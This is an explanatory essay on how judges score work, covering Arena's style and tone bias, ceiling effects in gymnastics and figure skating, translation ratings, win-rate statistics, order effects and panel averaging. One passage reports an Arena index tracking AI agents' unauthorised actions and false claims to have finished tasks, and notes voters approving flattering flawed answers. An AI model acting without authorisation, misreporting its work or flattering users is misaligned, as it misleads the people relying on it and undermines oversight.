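Tone can also affect votes. Arena had an AI model classify the tone of chatbots' answers and found that "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 model fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people also approve flawed answers that tell them what they want to hear, which is flattery rather than cheerfulness.

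All these adjustments share a weakness, which LMSYS acknowledged. An answer may be longer because it explains a necessary step, but the formula treats useful length the same as padding. If the first system in the made-up example wrote more because it was more thorough, the adjustment removed credit it deserved. Researchers could check this by testing the same answers with and without the padding.

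The right adjustment also varies with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, so in August 2025 the site stopped adjusting that ranking for style by default. In May 2026, Arena reported that when a comparison interrupted an ordinary chat, voters favored systems from the company whose system they had already been talking to. It added a correction for this bias.

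Arena has also started to measure what systems do. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The leaderboard uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. In October, Arena added an index that covers unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A polished answer helps less on these measures, but they can still reward the wrong thing. One of Arena's early scores gave a system credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, so a system that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026.

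### Isn't good presentation part of the job?

Adjusting for style can seem unfair to a system that writes well. A chapter of *The RLHF Book* (Manning) argues that style is valuable and inseparable from the information itself. It says that people widely attribute Llama 3's high scores on Chatbot Arena to its more fun personality, and that making a model more fun benefits its users. The argument works well for casual conversation, where the user's enjoyment is a large part of success.

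This argument also applies well to much professional work. A homeowner who can't find the recommended repair in a surveyor's report has received a worse report, even if every sentence in it is true. If two reports are equally accurate, judges should prefer the one that is easier to use, and removing the effect of headings or length would hide a real difference in quality. The same goes for GDPval, where win rates varied widely by file format and a well-designed slide is part of what the client asked for.

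The argument fails when presentation hides an error or makes up for one that the client would care about. Researchers can check for this by having someone assess the work's accuracy separately. In the surveyors' case, suppose a system and human surveyors each write reports on 100 damp walls, and judges prefer the system's report for 64 of them. A builder who hasn't seen the judges' choices then opens up each wall to find the cause.

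| Which report named the wrong cause? | Pairs | Judges preferred the system's report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 37 |
| Only the system's | 25 | 15 |
| Only the human's | 15 | 12 |

In the first row, the system deserves its 37 wins, because both reports were right and surveyors found its version better. In the second row, judges preferred the system's report 60% of the time even though it was wrong, nearly the same as the 62% in the first row. They seem to have missed most of its errors. If a report with the right cause always beat one with the wrong cause, the system would win 37 + 0 + 15, or 52 comparisons. It would still be slightly ahead, but most of its original lead came from wrong reports that were well presented.

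Asking the original judges to add a mark for accuracy would be cheaper, but it may not work. When *Style Over Substance* tried scoring different qualities separately, AI judges became better at assessing factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. Hosking and colleagues found a likely reason. When they showed crowd workers an answer to a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less true, the workers marked it as less factual. This is the halo effect again, and someone who checks the facts directly avoids it.

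## What happens near the top of a scoring scale?

Judges who are fair, careful and indifferent to presentation can still fail to record how much better one excellent performance is than another. The scale may have no higher mark to give, or the judges may not see the difference. When scores bunch at the top of the scale and hide real differences, researchers call it a ceiling effect. A longer scale can help with the first problem and more expert judges can help with the second, but neither remedy works for the other problem.

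Suppose one gymnastics routine is truly worth 9.5 and another 11.5, but the highest mark is 10. Each judge's impression includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a judge whose impression is above 10 has to write 10. This cap affects only 16% of the weaker routine's marks and lowers its average to 9.46. Almost every judge gives the stronger routine a 10, so its average is 10.00. The averages therefore differ by 0.54 instead of 2, and adding a hundred more judges would only make the 0.54 more precise.

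The averages at least put those two routines in the right order. If the routines deserved 10.5 and 11.5, the average marks would be 9.96 and 10.00, and a panel of five would give straight 10s to both about 42% of the time. But if one of those judges were asked which routine was better, she would be right 92% of the time, so she can see the difference but has no way to record it on the scale. If she were right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, the scale would not be the problem.

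### The end of the perfect 10

Gymnastics used to cap the points a routine could earn for difficulty. According to Maths Careers, a website about jobs that use mathematics, a women's routine started at 8.8 points and a men's at 8.4, and difficult moves earned bonus points up to a total of 10. Judges then deducted 0.1 for a small mistake and 0.5 for a fall.

Suppose scores are capped at 10, and one gymnast's routine is just hard enough to reach 10, while her rival's would have earned 10.8 without the cap. The first gymnast makes two small mistakes and scores 9.8. The rival makes three and scores 9.7, so she loses despite a much harder routine. Under these rules, once a gymnast's routine was hard enough to reach 10, adding a harder move increased the risk of a mistake and could not raise her score.

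At the 2004 Olympics in Athens, the crowd held up the men's horizontal bar final for almost ten minutes in protest at Alexei Nemov's score, and the judges changed it. Nellie Kim, a senior official at FIG, later said everyone understood that his routine was riskier and more interesting, but "judges did not have the tools to appreciate what he had done". On her account, the judges saw the difference and the scale was at fault. Reuters' *Judging change puts perfection out of reach* (2005) describes a second controversy that contributed to the reform. Officials made an error that can happen on any scale, wrongly taking a tenth of a point from Yang Tae-young of South Korea, and Paul Hamm of the United States won the all-round title.

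The new system, used at the 2006 world championships, gave difficulty a separate score with no upper limit. Kim said a final score could now be "12, it could be 17 or whatever", according to RTÉ's *New system puts perfection out of reach*. The Olympic website's *Artistic Gymnastics* says the aim was greater variation between athletes' performances. In the example above, the rival's extra 0.8 for difficulty would now outweigh her extra mistake. Critics feared that gymnasts would risk injury by chasing higher scores. Kim replied that stricter deductions would make it wiser to perform a more normal skill perfectly.

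American college gymnastics kept 10 as its top score. The student newspaper LSU Reveille (2026) reported that Kailin Chio of Louisiana State University received thirteen 10s in 2026, including one for a vault that all six judges marked as perfect. Her scores can't show which of the thirteen routines was best. Such ties can come from a scale with too few marks, but also from judges who choose not to use the lower marks available. Just Women's Sports reports that judges in recent years gave record numbers of 10s, including controversial ones for imperfect routines, before they became stricter in 2025.

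### The 2026 Olympic free dance

Figure skating still has a maximum for the marks that depend most on judges' opinions. In the free dance at the 2026 Olympics, nine judges each gave every couple three of these component marks, for composition, presentation and skating skills. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) shows that all 54 marks for the top two couples were between 9.25 and 10.00.

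| Mark | First couple | Second couple |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 6 | 3 |
| 9.75 | 15 | 12 |
| 9.50 | 6 | 10 |
| 9.25 | 0 | 2 |

The judges used four of the scale's 40 possible marks. The two couples had the same trimmed mean for presentation, 9.82. The third couple's 27 marks were also all between 9.25 and 10.00.

The cap explains only part of why the two couples' scores were so close, because just 9 of the 54 marks were 10.00. A judge who thought the first couple far better than the second could have given the second couple 8.5. The marks alone don't show whether the two couples were almost equal or the judges were reluctant to go below 9 for any leading couple.

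The effect of a scale's upper limit is clearer in the grades for individual elements, such as lifts and spins. These grades stop at +5, and 41 of the first couple's 81 grades were +5. All nine judges gave the couple's choreographic step sequence a +5, so a rival who danced a better one could not have received a higher grade.

Judges' marks also varied less for the best couples. The winners' 27 component marks spanned half a point, while the 19th-place couple's ran from 6.50 to 8.25.

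### Do judges agree more about better work?

Gymnastics judges also disagree less about better routines, which is evidence against the idea that excellent performances are always harder to judge. Mercier and Heiniger took the median mark for each routine as its control score, c, and calculated how far judges typically were from it at each level of quality. A simple curve fitted the results closely:

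standard deviation of judging error = max(α + β·exp(γc), 0.05)

The researchers estimated the constants α, β and γ from past marks, separately for different disciplines and apparatus. The error falls as c rises, and the 0.05 keeps it from reaching zero. On women's floor exercise, for example, the fitted curve would otherwise reach zero before c reaches 10, implying that judges make no errors on a superb routine.

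The cap is unlikely to cause this pattern, because the data contained no marks close to 10. A better explanation is that execution judges deduct for faults, and better routines have fewer faults to miss. Suppose a routine has 30 faults worth 0.1 each, and each judge has a 20% chance of missing any one of them. The judges' marks will have a standard deviation of 0.22. With ten faults, it will be 0.13, even though the judges are just as likely to miss each one.

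Smaller judging errors don't necessarily make gymnasts easier to rank. Mercier and Heiniger's data show that vault judges are especially accurate, but many gymnasts perform the same vaults about equally well, so their scores are very close. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.31 points, she will correctly order two routines that are 0.6 points apart about 91% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.09 and the gap is only 0.1, she will do so about 78% of the time.

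Mercier and Heiniger studied eight sports and found that judges agreed more about the best performances in seven of them, including diving, ski jumping and figure skating. Some of this agreement is unavoidable when marks are near the maximum. If the median of nine marks is 9.75 and the maximum is 10, at least five of the marks must be between 9.75 and 10.

Dressage, in which riders guide horses through set movements, was the exception. Its judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as performances approached perfection. Mercier and Heiniger's simplest explanation is that the judges have different ideas of what a very good performance is, such as what makes a pirouette worth 9.0.

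Open-ended professional work may be more like dressage. A short story can be free of mistakes and still be dull, so the best stories differ from ordinary ones mainly in what they add. Judges have to decide how much an original idea or an unusual structure is worth, and ambitious work may give them more to disagree about. Two excellent legal briefs may also be good in different ways, one short and forceful and the other answering every possible objection.

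A subjective criterion doesn't always have this effect. Mercier and Heiniger were surprised to find that judges of artistry in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics followed almost the same pattern as execution judges. Those judges had training and a shared rulebook, which most people who judge AI work lack.

### Translations that all scored about 90

Ratings of AI translations have clustered together even when there was room above them on the scale. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, including a human translation and those of the seven top-rated systems. In the original ratings for the sampled texts, the human translation and six of the systems scored between 85.6 and 90.5 out of 100, with no statistically significant differences between them. A reader could easily have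 concluded that six systems had matched a human translator.

Popov and colleagues had two other sets of judges score the same translations. The first were native Russian speakers with advanced English, who used the same method as the original raters. The second were 13 professional translators with degrees in translation or linguistics, who used a more detailed method. In the table, a segment is roughly a paragraph, and translations are in different groups if their overall scores differ significantly.

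| Judges | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Groups among the eight translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Native speakers | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The original raters still had room on the scale, since they could have given scores up to 100 or scored weaker translations well below 85. The native speakers used the same scale and found far more differences. The main limit was therefore what the original raters noticed in about half a minute. The professionals marked 90% of the errors the original raters had found, while the original raters marked only 21% of the errors the professionals found.

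It is less clear how much the professionals' expertise, the extra time and the more detailed method each contributed to their advantage. No one can prove that every additional error they marked was real, because translations have no perfect answer key.

Scores can also bunch when they average different qualities. The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately. The system called Dubformer was more accurate than the human translator (83.7 against 80.8) but less fluent (84.1 against 87.1), so both averaged about 83.9.

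Organisers can spread scores out by choosing harder tasks. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper about a translation system from the company Cohere, reports that human judges found far fewer errors in one system's translations on the 2024 WMT test than on the 2026 test. It calls the older test "nearly solved" for widely used languages. But whether a test seems solved can depend on how closely the judges look. The professionals in Popov and colleagues' study found almost five errors per segment on the older test, though they were judging earlier systems.

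Showing judges several translations together may also help. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations either one at a time or several side by side. With three on the screen, the average difference between two judges' scores fell from 20 points out of 100 to 17, and judging took less time. However, the judges marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 instead of 1.9), so their closer agreement did not come from finding more mistakes.

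Checklist scores can also reach the top of their scale. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of a system that writes up medical consultations. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians wrote separate checklists, which an AI model used to score the system's notes. As the system improved, the median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores reached 100%.

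Agreement between the rankings from the two clinicians' checklists fell at the same time, from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The researchers reused the same checklists, so the clinicians hadn't become less consistent. The notes had become so similar in quality that small differences between the checklists had more effect on the rankings. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the research, but a fall in agreement hardly makes its product look better.

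### Does a win rate have an upper limit?

Judges who compare two works aren't limited by the top of a scoring scale, because they can always say that one is better. Patwardhan and colleagues listed "No 'upper limit'" as an advantage of GDPval. They argued that some measures soon stop distinguishing between systems, whereas a test based on win rates can keep distinguishing between them if researchers replace the human baseline with increasingly strong AI models.

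That argument is right about the method, but no win rate can exceed 100%. If judges always choose the better work, a system that leads the average expert by 1 standard deviation of work quality has a win rate of 76%. A lead of 2 gives 92% and a lead of 3 gives 98.3%, after which the win rate hardly rises. In 1,980 comparisons, the number in each system's main GDPval results, a system with a lead of 3 would lose about 34 times and one with a lead of 4 about five times. A system with a lead of 5 would probably not lose at all.

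A win rate near 100% shows that the system is well ahead, but not how far ahead. A few careless judgements could also outnumber the losses the system deserved. Two systems with win rates of 99.8% and 99.9% might differ greatly in quality, or one might have had a more careless judge.

Judges' errors also affect win rates well below 100%. Suppose that a judge's impression of each work includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of s, measured in the same units as m. Both works' errors add to the variation in the lead that she sees, so

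win rate = Φ(m / √(2 + 2s²))

The table shows how quickly these errors, or noise, can hide a lead.

| System's lead (m) | No noise (s = 0) | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

A system that leads by 2 but is compared by very noisy judges has a lower win rate than one that leads by 1 and is compared by perfect judges. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the noise pulls the expected result towards 50%. The noise would also hide how far behind a bad system was.

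The rate at which judges agree gives a rough idea of how noisy they are. If the two sides are equally good on average and there are no ties, this model implies that two judges will choose the same work with a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(1/(1 + s²)) / π

GDPval's human judges agreed 71% of the time, which corresponds to a noise level s of about 0.8. With that much noise, a lead of 1 would give a win rate of 71%, compared with 76% if the judges were perfect. OpenAI reported a win rate of 61% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with no ties allowed, which would imply a lead of about 0.4 with perfect judges and about 0.5 with an s of 0.8. So this noise probably hid only a small part of the lead. But the calculation doesn't account for mistakes that the judges share, because two judges who miss the same error still agree.

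The noise in judges' scores may grow as systems improve. Suppose a system's lead doubles from 1 to 2, but its work also becomes harder to assess, which raises the noise, s, from 1 to 3. Its win rate would fall from 69% to 67%, and the company might wrongly conclude that the new version was no better.

The stronger baseline that Patwardhan and colleagues suggest solves the problem of win rates close to 100%. If an older system beats professionals 98% of the time, a new one can be compared with the older system instead, and the result will again be far enough from 100% to show progress. But that result compares two AI systems. To estimate the new system's lead over professionals, researchers would have to add the two leads, which works only if judges value the same qualities in both comparisons. Judges might have preferred the older system to professionals for its accuracy, and the new system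 to the older one for its layout.

A stronger human baseline leaves much more room to measure further improvement while still comparing the system with people. If perfect judges compare a system at the 99th percentile with the best of ten experts instead of a random expert, its win rate falls from 95% to 75%. But paying ten experts to attempt every task would be expensive.

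## Do order and earlier scores change a judge's marks?

Judges rarely see a performance on its own. Suppose a judge is marking twenty letters, each out of 10, and one of them deserves a 6. If she reads it just after an excellent letter, some of her good impression may carry over and lead her to give it a 7, which is called assimilation. Or it may look weak by comparison and get a 5, which is called contrast.

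Marks can also depend on a letter's place in the pile, a colleague's score or the judge's expectations. She may give a superb first letter only an 8, to leave room for a better one. If she knows that a colleague gave a letter a 9, she may score it closer to 9, and if she assumes that the best letters come last, she may give later letters higher marks. Anchoring is the general name for the pull of an earlier score, performance or expectation on a later judgement. It includes assimilation and conformity with colleagues, but not contrast, which pushes marks the other way.

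### After a strong performance

In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher when the previous gymnast had done well than when the previous gymnast had done poorly, an effect called assimilation. They tested the explanation that judges who notice similarities between two gymnasts look for more similarities, while judges who notice differences look for more differences. In one laboratory experiment, they varied the gymnasts' apparent nationalities. The second gymnast's mark moved towards the first's when the two seemed to come from the same country, and away from it when they did not.

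The Olympic result may have a simpler explanation, because the starting order was not random. Coaches usually put their best gymnasts last, so good gymnasts tend to follow other good gymnasts. Consecutive scores would therefore be correlated even if earlier routines had no effect on the judges.

Joustra and colleagues avoided this problem by using only apparatus finals, where the starting order is random. In 862 men's and 572 women's routines, they found no relationship between a gymnast's execution mark and the previous gymnast's. They estimated that following a routine one standard deviation better lowered a mark by 0.013 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.055, so any real effect in those finals was small.

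In diving, the evidence points towards contrast. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 marks from eight finals at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Within single rounds, the correlation between one mark and the next was negative in six of the finals, from −0.19 to −0.36, and about zero in the other two, the women's finals in 2016. Kramer had predicted assimilation, and high marks did tend to follow high marks when he combined all the rounds. But neighbouring marks would be similar anyway in the combined data, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower.

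That result is weaker evidence of a contrast effect than it looks. Only eight pairs dive in each round, and the pair that follows the best dive must have done a worse one. With fair judges and a random order, the expected correlation is therefore −1/7, or about −0.14, rather than zero. The average of Kramer's eight correlations is −0.21. The eleven judges also watched the same dives in the same order, so their marks are not eleven independent tests. There may have been some contrast, but much of the pattern would have appeared without it.

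Research on marking essays, which are closer to most AI work, is also divided. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes early experiments in which markers, usually untrained, gave mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Its own evidence showed the opposite effect, assimilation, in which an essay's mark moves towards the mark of the essay before it. Nobody can safely assume whether a strong piece of AI work will raise or lower the next piece's mark.

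### Does it help to go last?

A contestant's place in the order may affect the score even if the previous performance does not. Joustra and colleagues found that female gymnasts who performed later in a final received higher execution marks, by 0.01 to 0.03 points per place. Going last of eight instead of first was therefore worth up to about 0.2 points. At the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor, who performed second, and Aly Raisman, who performed last, had equal total scores on the balance beam. Raisman won the bronze medal because her execution score was higher.

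The judges may not have caused this effect. A gymnast who performs late knows what score she needs, which may help her perform better. But judges mark artistry only in the women's events, which gives them more room for opinion there, and Joustra and colleagues found no effect of order in the men's events. However, the estimates for women and men (0.044 and 0.006 standard deviations per place) are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

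Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, studied 580 appearances in men's finals from 2013 to 2024, including some that Joustra and colleagues had covered. Starting position had no significant relationship with final rank or medals on any apparatus. When they split each final into halves, they found a significant difference only on the pommel horse, where gymnasts in the second half won 23 medals and those in the first half won 13. But testing six apparatus gives about a one in four chance of at least one such result even if order never matters.

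Joustra and colleagues review research that found later contestants have also done better in figure skating, the Eurovision Song Contest and a leading piano competition. This may be because judges become more generous. Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema found that people tend to give higher scores the longer they have been judging, whether they are marking dances or essays (University of Virginia, *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*). If judges scored all the human work before any of the AI's, such a rise would favour the AI.

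### Leaving room for something better

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, propose that going first hurts good contestants but helps bad ones. If judges instead grew more generous over time, every late contestant would benefit.

A professor who examines students one after another doesn't know at first how good the later ones will be. If she gives the first student an A and the next is far better, she has to give both the same grade. A B or a C is less risky, so she avoids extreme grades until she has seen enough students to settle her scale, a process the researchers call calibration. As a result, an excellent student who goes first may get a B, and a terrible one may avoid an F.

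In one experiment, German football referees watched ten fouls, chosen by experts so that each had about a 50% chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls as a series, in match order, gave a card 36.4% of the time. Those who judged each foul on its own, in random order, gave one 47.3% of the time.

That difference could have come from the fouls the referees had already seen rather than from caution about later ones. Another experiment ruled this out by having every judge mark the same single gymnastics routine as bad, average or good. *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* reports that 12 of the 21 judges who expected to mark only that routine (57%) chose "bad" or "good", compared with 5 of the 20 who expected to mark eight (25%). This supports caution as the explanation, but the gap would have been much smaller if a few judges had chosen differently.

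Experienced judges also seem to avoid extreme marks early in a series. Unkelbach and Memmert describe experiments in which students and professors graded videos of oral exams. Both groups graded good performances lower, and poor ones higher, when they saw them first rather than fifth. Good performances received an A 11.5% of the time when seen fifth and never when seen first.

If judges are cautious because they don't know the range of performances, showing them the range should make them less cautious. *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015) tested this with handball coaches who graded 20 young players. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. In their first ten grades for a dribbling course, these coaches used the top or bottom grade 7.3% of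 the time, compared with 1.3% for coaches who had seen no examples.

### Marks that judges expect or already know

Coaches usually put their best gymnasts last, so judges learn to expect better routines as a team's turn goes on. At a 1973 college competition, John Scheer created two versions of the event with each team's first and fourth gymnasts swapped. Certified judges gave higher scores to gymnasts who performed fourth, according to Journal of Young Investigators' *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017). The article also quotes Olympic coach Don Peters, who thought judges saved points for later gymnasts, much as the calibration account predicts.

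In *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, Plessner (1999) studied the stage of judging at which expectations affect marks. He showed 48 judges videos of a men's team competition in which the same routines appeared either first or fifth in the team. Position affected the marks in some cases, depending on how difficult the judging task was. Part of the effect came from how judges perceived single elements, before they added up the deductions. This differs from the effect of a famous gymnast's reputation, since judges can expect more of an unknown gymnast just because of going last.

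A checklist may not protect an AI evaluation from this effect, because expectations can change how a judge scores each item. If organisers always show an old system's work first and the newest system's last, judges may expect an improvement and give the newest system higher scores as a result.

Judges can also influence one another. In some sports they see their colleagues' scores after each performance, a practice known as open feedback. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, divided 27 certified judges into panels and had them mark 30 videos. In the first 15, judges who received feedback gave marks closer to those of the rest of their panel. When the researchers removed the feedback, the conformity disappeared. They concluded that judges had conformed to avoid standing out, not because they had learned from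 colleagues what a good performance was. In earlier research on synchronised swimming, the conformity had continued after feedback was removed.

Status may add to the pressure to conform. In judo, two judges had to make any corrections to the referee's score in public, and *Judges in judo conform to the referee* reports that they tended to go along with the referee. A junior lawyer who can see a partner's verdict on an AI system's memo is in a similar position. If judges can see one another's marks, their agreement is weak evidence of reliability, because some of them may have copied.

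Marks from a computer program can have a similar influence. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), people evaluated translations in which a program had already marked possible errors. Their final evaluations contained three times as many marked errors as those done without the program. The researchers suggest that the program's marks may have drawn people's attention to the translations' faults. The program may also have found real errors that people would have missed, but the evaluations made with it were not fully independent.

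### Which version do judges read first?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred the second of two AI answers in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. People may favour what they read last, but the researchers note that stronger systems may have written more of the second answers.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI answers in several languages, tested whether order affected human verdicts by repeating 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. More than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Even if every changed verdict favoured the same position, a system always shown in that position would win at most 55% of its comparisons with an equally good rival, ignoring ties.

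Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested whether the order in which judges saw two answers affected their judgments. The answers responded to search queries, and half were written by people and half by GPT-4o. They reasoned that if order mattered, judges who saw a pair in the same order would agree more often than judges who saw it in different orders. Agreement was almost the same in both cases, and it hardly changed between the first and second halves of the judges' questionnaires.

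But this test could miss a bias large enough to matter. If judges choose the first of two equal answers 55% of the time, two judges who see the same order will agree 50.5% of the time, and two who see opposite orders will agree 49.5% of the time. Agreement differs by only one percentage point, but a system that always came first would gain five points in its win rate. Together, the three sources suggest that position has at most a small effect on people who judge AI text.

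Showing judges the human version first and calling it the standard is riskier. A judge who has just read a professional's letter may take its structure as the right one and mark the system down for choosing another. If the professional's letter is poor, the system's may look better than it is. These risks were smaller for the coaches who watched examples before grading, because their examples showed the whole range and came from players who were not in the test.

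Contrast can also exaggerate the gap between two works. Suppose the human version deserves a 6 and the system's an 8, and the judge moves the second mark away from the first by a fifth of the gap. If she reads the human version first, the marks are 6 and 8.4. If she reads the system's first, they are 8 and 5.6. The gap is 2.4 instead of 2 either way, so swapping the order doesn't correct the exaggeration. Contrast wouldn't change her choice if she only had to pick the better version.

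### Weak runs and changing standards

A system might also benefit from contrast if judges read its work after a run of weak work. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a similar effect in scoring how subjective texts were. One annotator noticed a tendency to give lower scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones, though this is only one person's impression.

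*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looked for the same effect in votes on Arena. Voters were no harsher after a comparison that included a strong system, and in one analysis they were slightly milder. Over months, however, their verdicts became harsher as the systems on the site improved. Harshness and system quality rose together so steadily that the data can't show whether better systems made voters harsher.

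Slow changes like this make it a problem to reuse old human scores. If judges marked professionals' work in January and a system's work in October, the system may have faced stricter judges. Standards can even change between two sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day. The researchers had mixed all groups of examples in random order, so the change affected each group about equally, which made comparisons between groups more trustworthy than the percentages.

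### What random order can fix

Random order gives both sides the same chance of a favourable position, but it doesn't stop position from affecting judges, as Kramer points out in The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence*. The influence that remains depends on the type of order effect.

| Effect | Does random order balance the two sides? | What remains |
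|---|---|---|
| Marks rise or fall during a series | Yes, on average | Noise |
| The previous work changes the next mark | Yes, in a long mixed series | Noise |
| Judges favour one position in a pair | Yes, on average | Noise |
| Judges avoid extreme marks early on | Yes, on average | Noise and smaller gaps |
| Judges always read the human reference first | No | Possible bias |
| Judges see colleagues' marks | No | Copied errors |

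When works are judged in random order, a judge's early caution makes the gap between humans and a system smaller on average, because it moves both sides' marks towards the middle. Suppose a judge gives marks out of 10 to five human works that deserve a 6 and 15 system works that deserve an 8, so the gap should be 2. Her marks for the first five works she sees are only half as far from 5 as they should be. In random order, her caution is equally likely to affect either side's works, and the average gap is about 1.75. If the human works all come first, they get 5.5 and the system's get 8, so the gap grows to 2.5.

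The effects that a random order balances out over many contests can still decide a single one. In synchronised diving, officials draw the order once and keep it for every round, so a pair that follows the favourites in the first round will follow them in all the others. Kramer suggests a new draw for each round. Researchers who test AI can give each judge a different order, so that one unlucky draw doesn't affect the whole panel. The judges may then disagree more, because each will have seen different work before scoring the same piece.

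## Does a panel correct the errors of its members?

Showing each judge the items in a different order makes the judges' errors less alike, which helps because an average only cancels errors that differ. Suppose nine lawyers mark the same memo. One is tired and misses a good paragraph, another is in a generous mood, and a third misreads a date. These errors push the marks in different directions, so the average hardly moves. But if all nine have learned to admire a confident style, they will all mark a confident memo too high, and the panel's average will be too high as well.

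Let σ be the standard deviation of one judge's error, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To find the variance of the average error of n judges, we add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

variance of the panel's error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

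The second term shrinks as more judges join the panel, but the first doesn't change. The table shows the result when σ is 1.

| Judges | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.3, the average of nine judges' scores has an error variance 0.38 times that of a single judge, about the same as the average of 2.6 judges with unrelated errors. Adding more judges can't bring this below 0.3 times, because averaging doesn't remove errors that come from the judges' shared taste.

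The 0.3 is only an illustration, and no one can calculate the real figure from the marks alone, because judges who make the same mistake still agree. A shared error distorts the ranking when it favours one kind of work, such as confident memos, but not when it is the same for every work.

### Mean, trimmed mean, median or majority

The result also depends on how a panel combines its marks. Suppose five judges give a gymnast 8.0, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median are all 8.4. If the judge who gave the 8.0 wants the gymnast to win and gives a 10 instead, the mean rises to 8.8, while the trimmed mean and the median rise only to 8.6.

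The trimmed mean rises even though it leaves out the 10, because the 10 replaces the 8.8 as the highest mark. The 8.8 now counts, and the 8.2 drops out as the lowest. Trimming therefore limits one dishonest judge's influence but does not eliminate it.

This protection reduces precision somewhat when all the judges are honest. If nine judges' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the trimmed mean has about 6% more error variance than the plain mean, and the median has about 50% more. A majority vote discards even more information, because a judge who sees a large difference between two performances has no more influence than one who can barely tell them apart. Neither the median nor a majority vote helps against an error that most of the panel shares. If five of nine judges overrate a skater by a point, the mean rises by 0.56, but the median can rise by the full point.

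Before the 2002 scandal, figure skating ranked skaters by their median rank among the judges. Zitzewitz explains that this gave strong protection against a dishonest minority but may have encouraged judges to form a dishonest majority. The later points system uses trimmed means, so the result also depends on how much a judge prefers one skater to another, not just on which skater the judge prefers.

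For some years the ISU also discarded judges' marks at random before trimming, for example those of three judges out of twelve. It argued that a corrupt group would then have to be larger to be sure of fixing a result. But the random removal could also change an honest result. At the 2006 world championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places without it.

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that ski jumping and especially skating excluded extreme marks too aggressively, which threw away information. He suggested that this might also have made vote trading easier in skating, where a deal between five of the nine judges was enough. The skating finding applies to the old median ranks, so it doesn't show that today's milder trimming discards too much.

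### The 2026 Olympic free dance

At the 2026 Winter Olympics, a different rule would have changed who won the free dance. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won it with 135.64 points, ahead of Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States with 134.67. The French couple had also led by 0.46 points after the rhythm dance, the first part of the event, and won the gold medal by 1.43 points overall.

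The two couples' elements had the same total base value, 46.79, so only the judges' grades and programme marks separated them. The ISU published every mark but not each judge's total. We can calculate those totals by converting the grades into points (one grade is worth 0.83 points on a choreographic element and 0.96 on a combination lift), doubling the three programme marks, and adding the base value.

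| Judge | France | United States | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137.45 | 129.74 | France by 7.71 |
| 2 | 134.19 | 134.88 | United States by 0.69 |
| 3 | 137.03 | 132.75 | France by 4.28 |
| 4 | 130.94 | 130.96 | United States by 0.02 |
| 5 | 133.57 | 137.67 | United States by 4.10 |
| 6 | 136.49 | 135.47 | France by 1.02 |
| 7 | 134.40 | 135.75 | United States by 1.35 |
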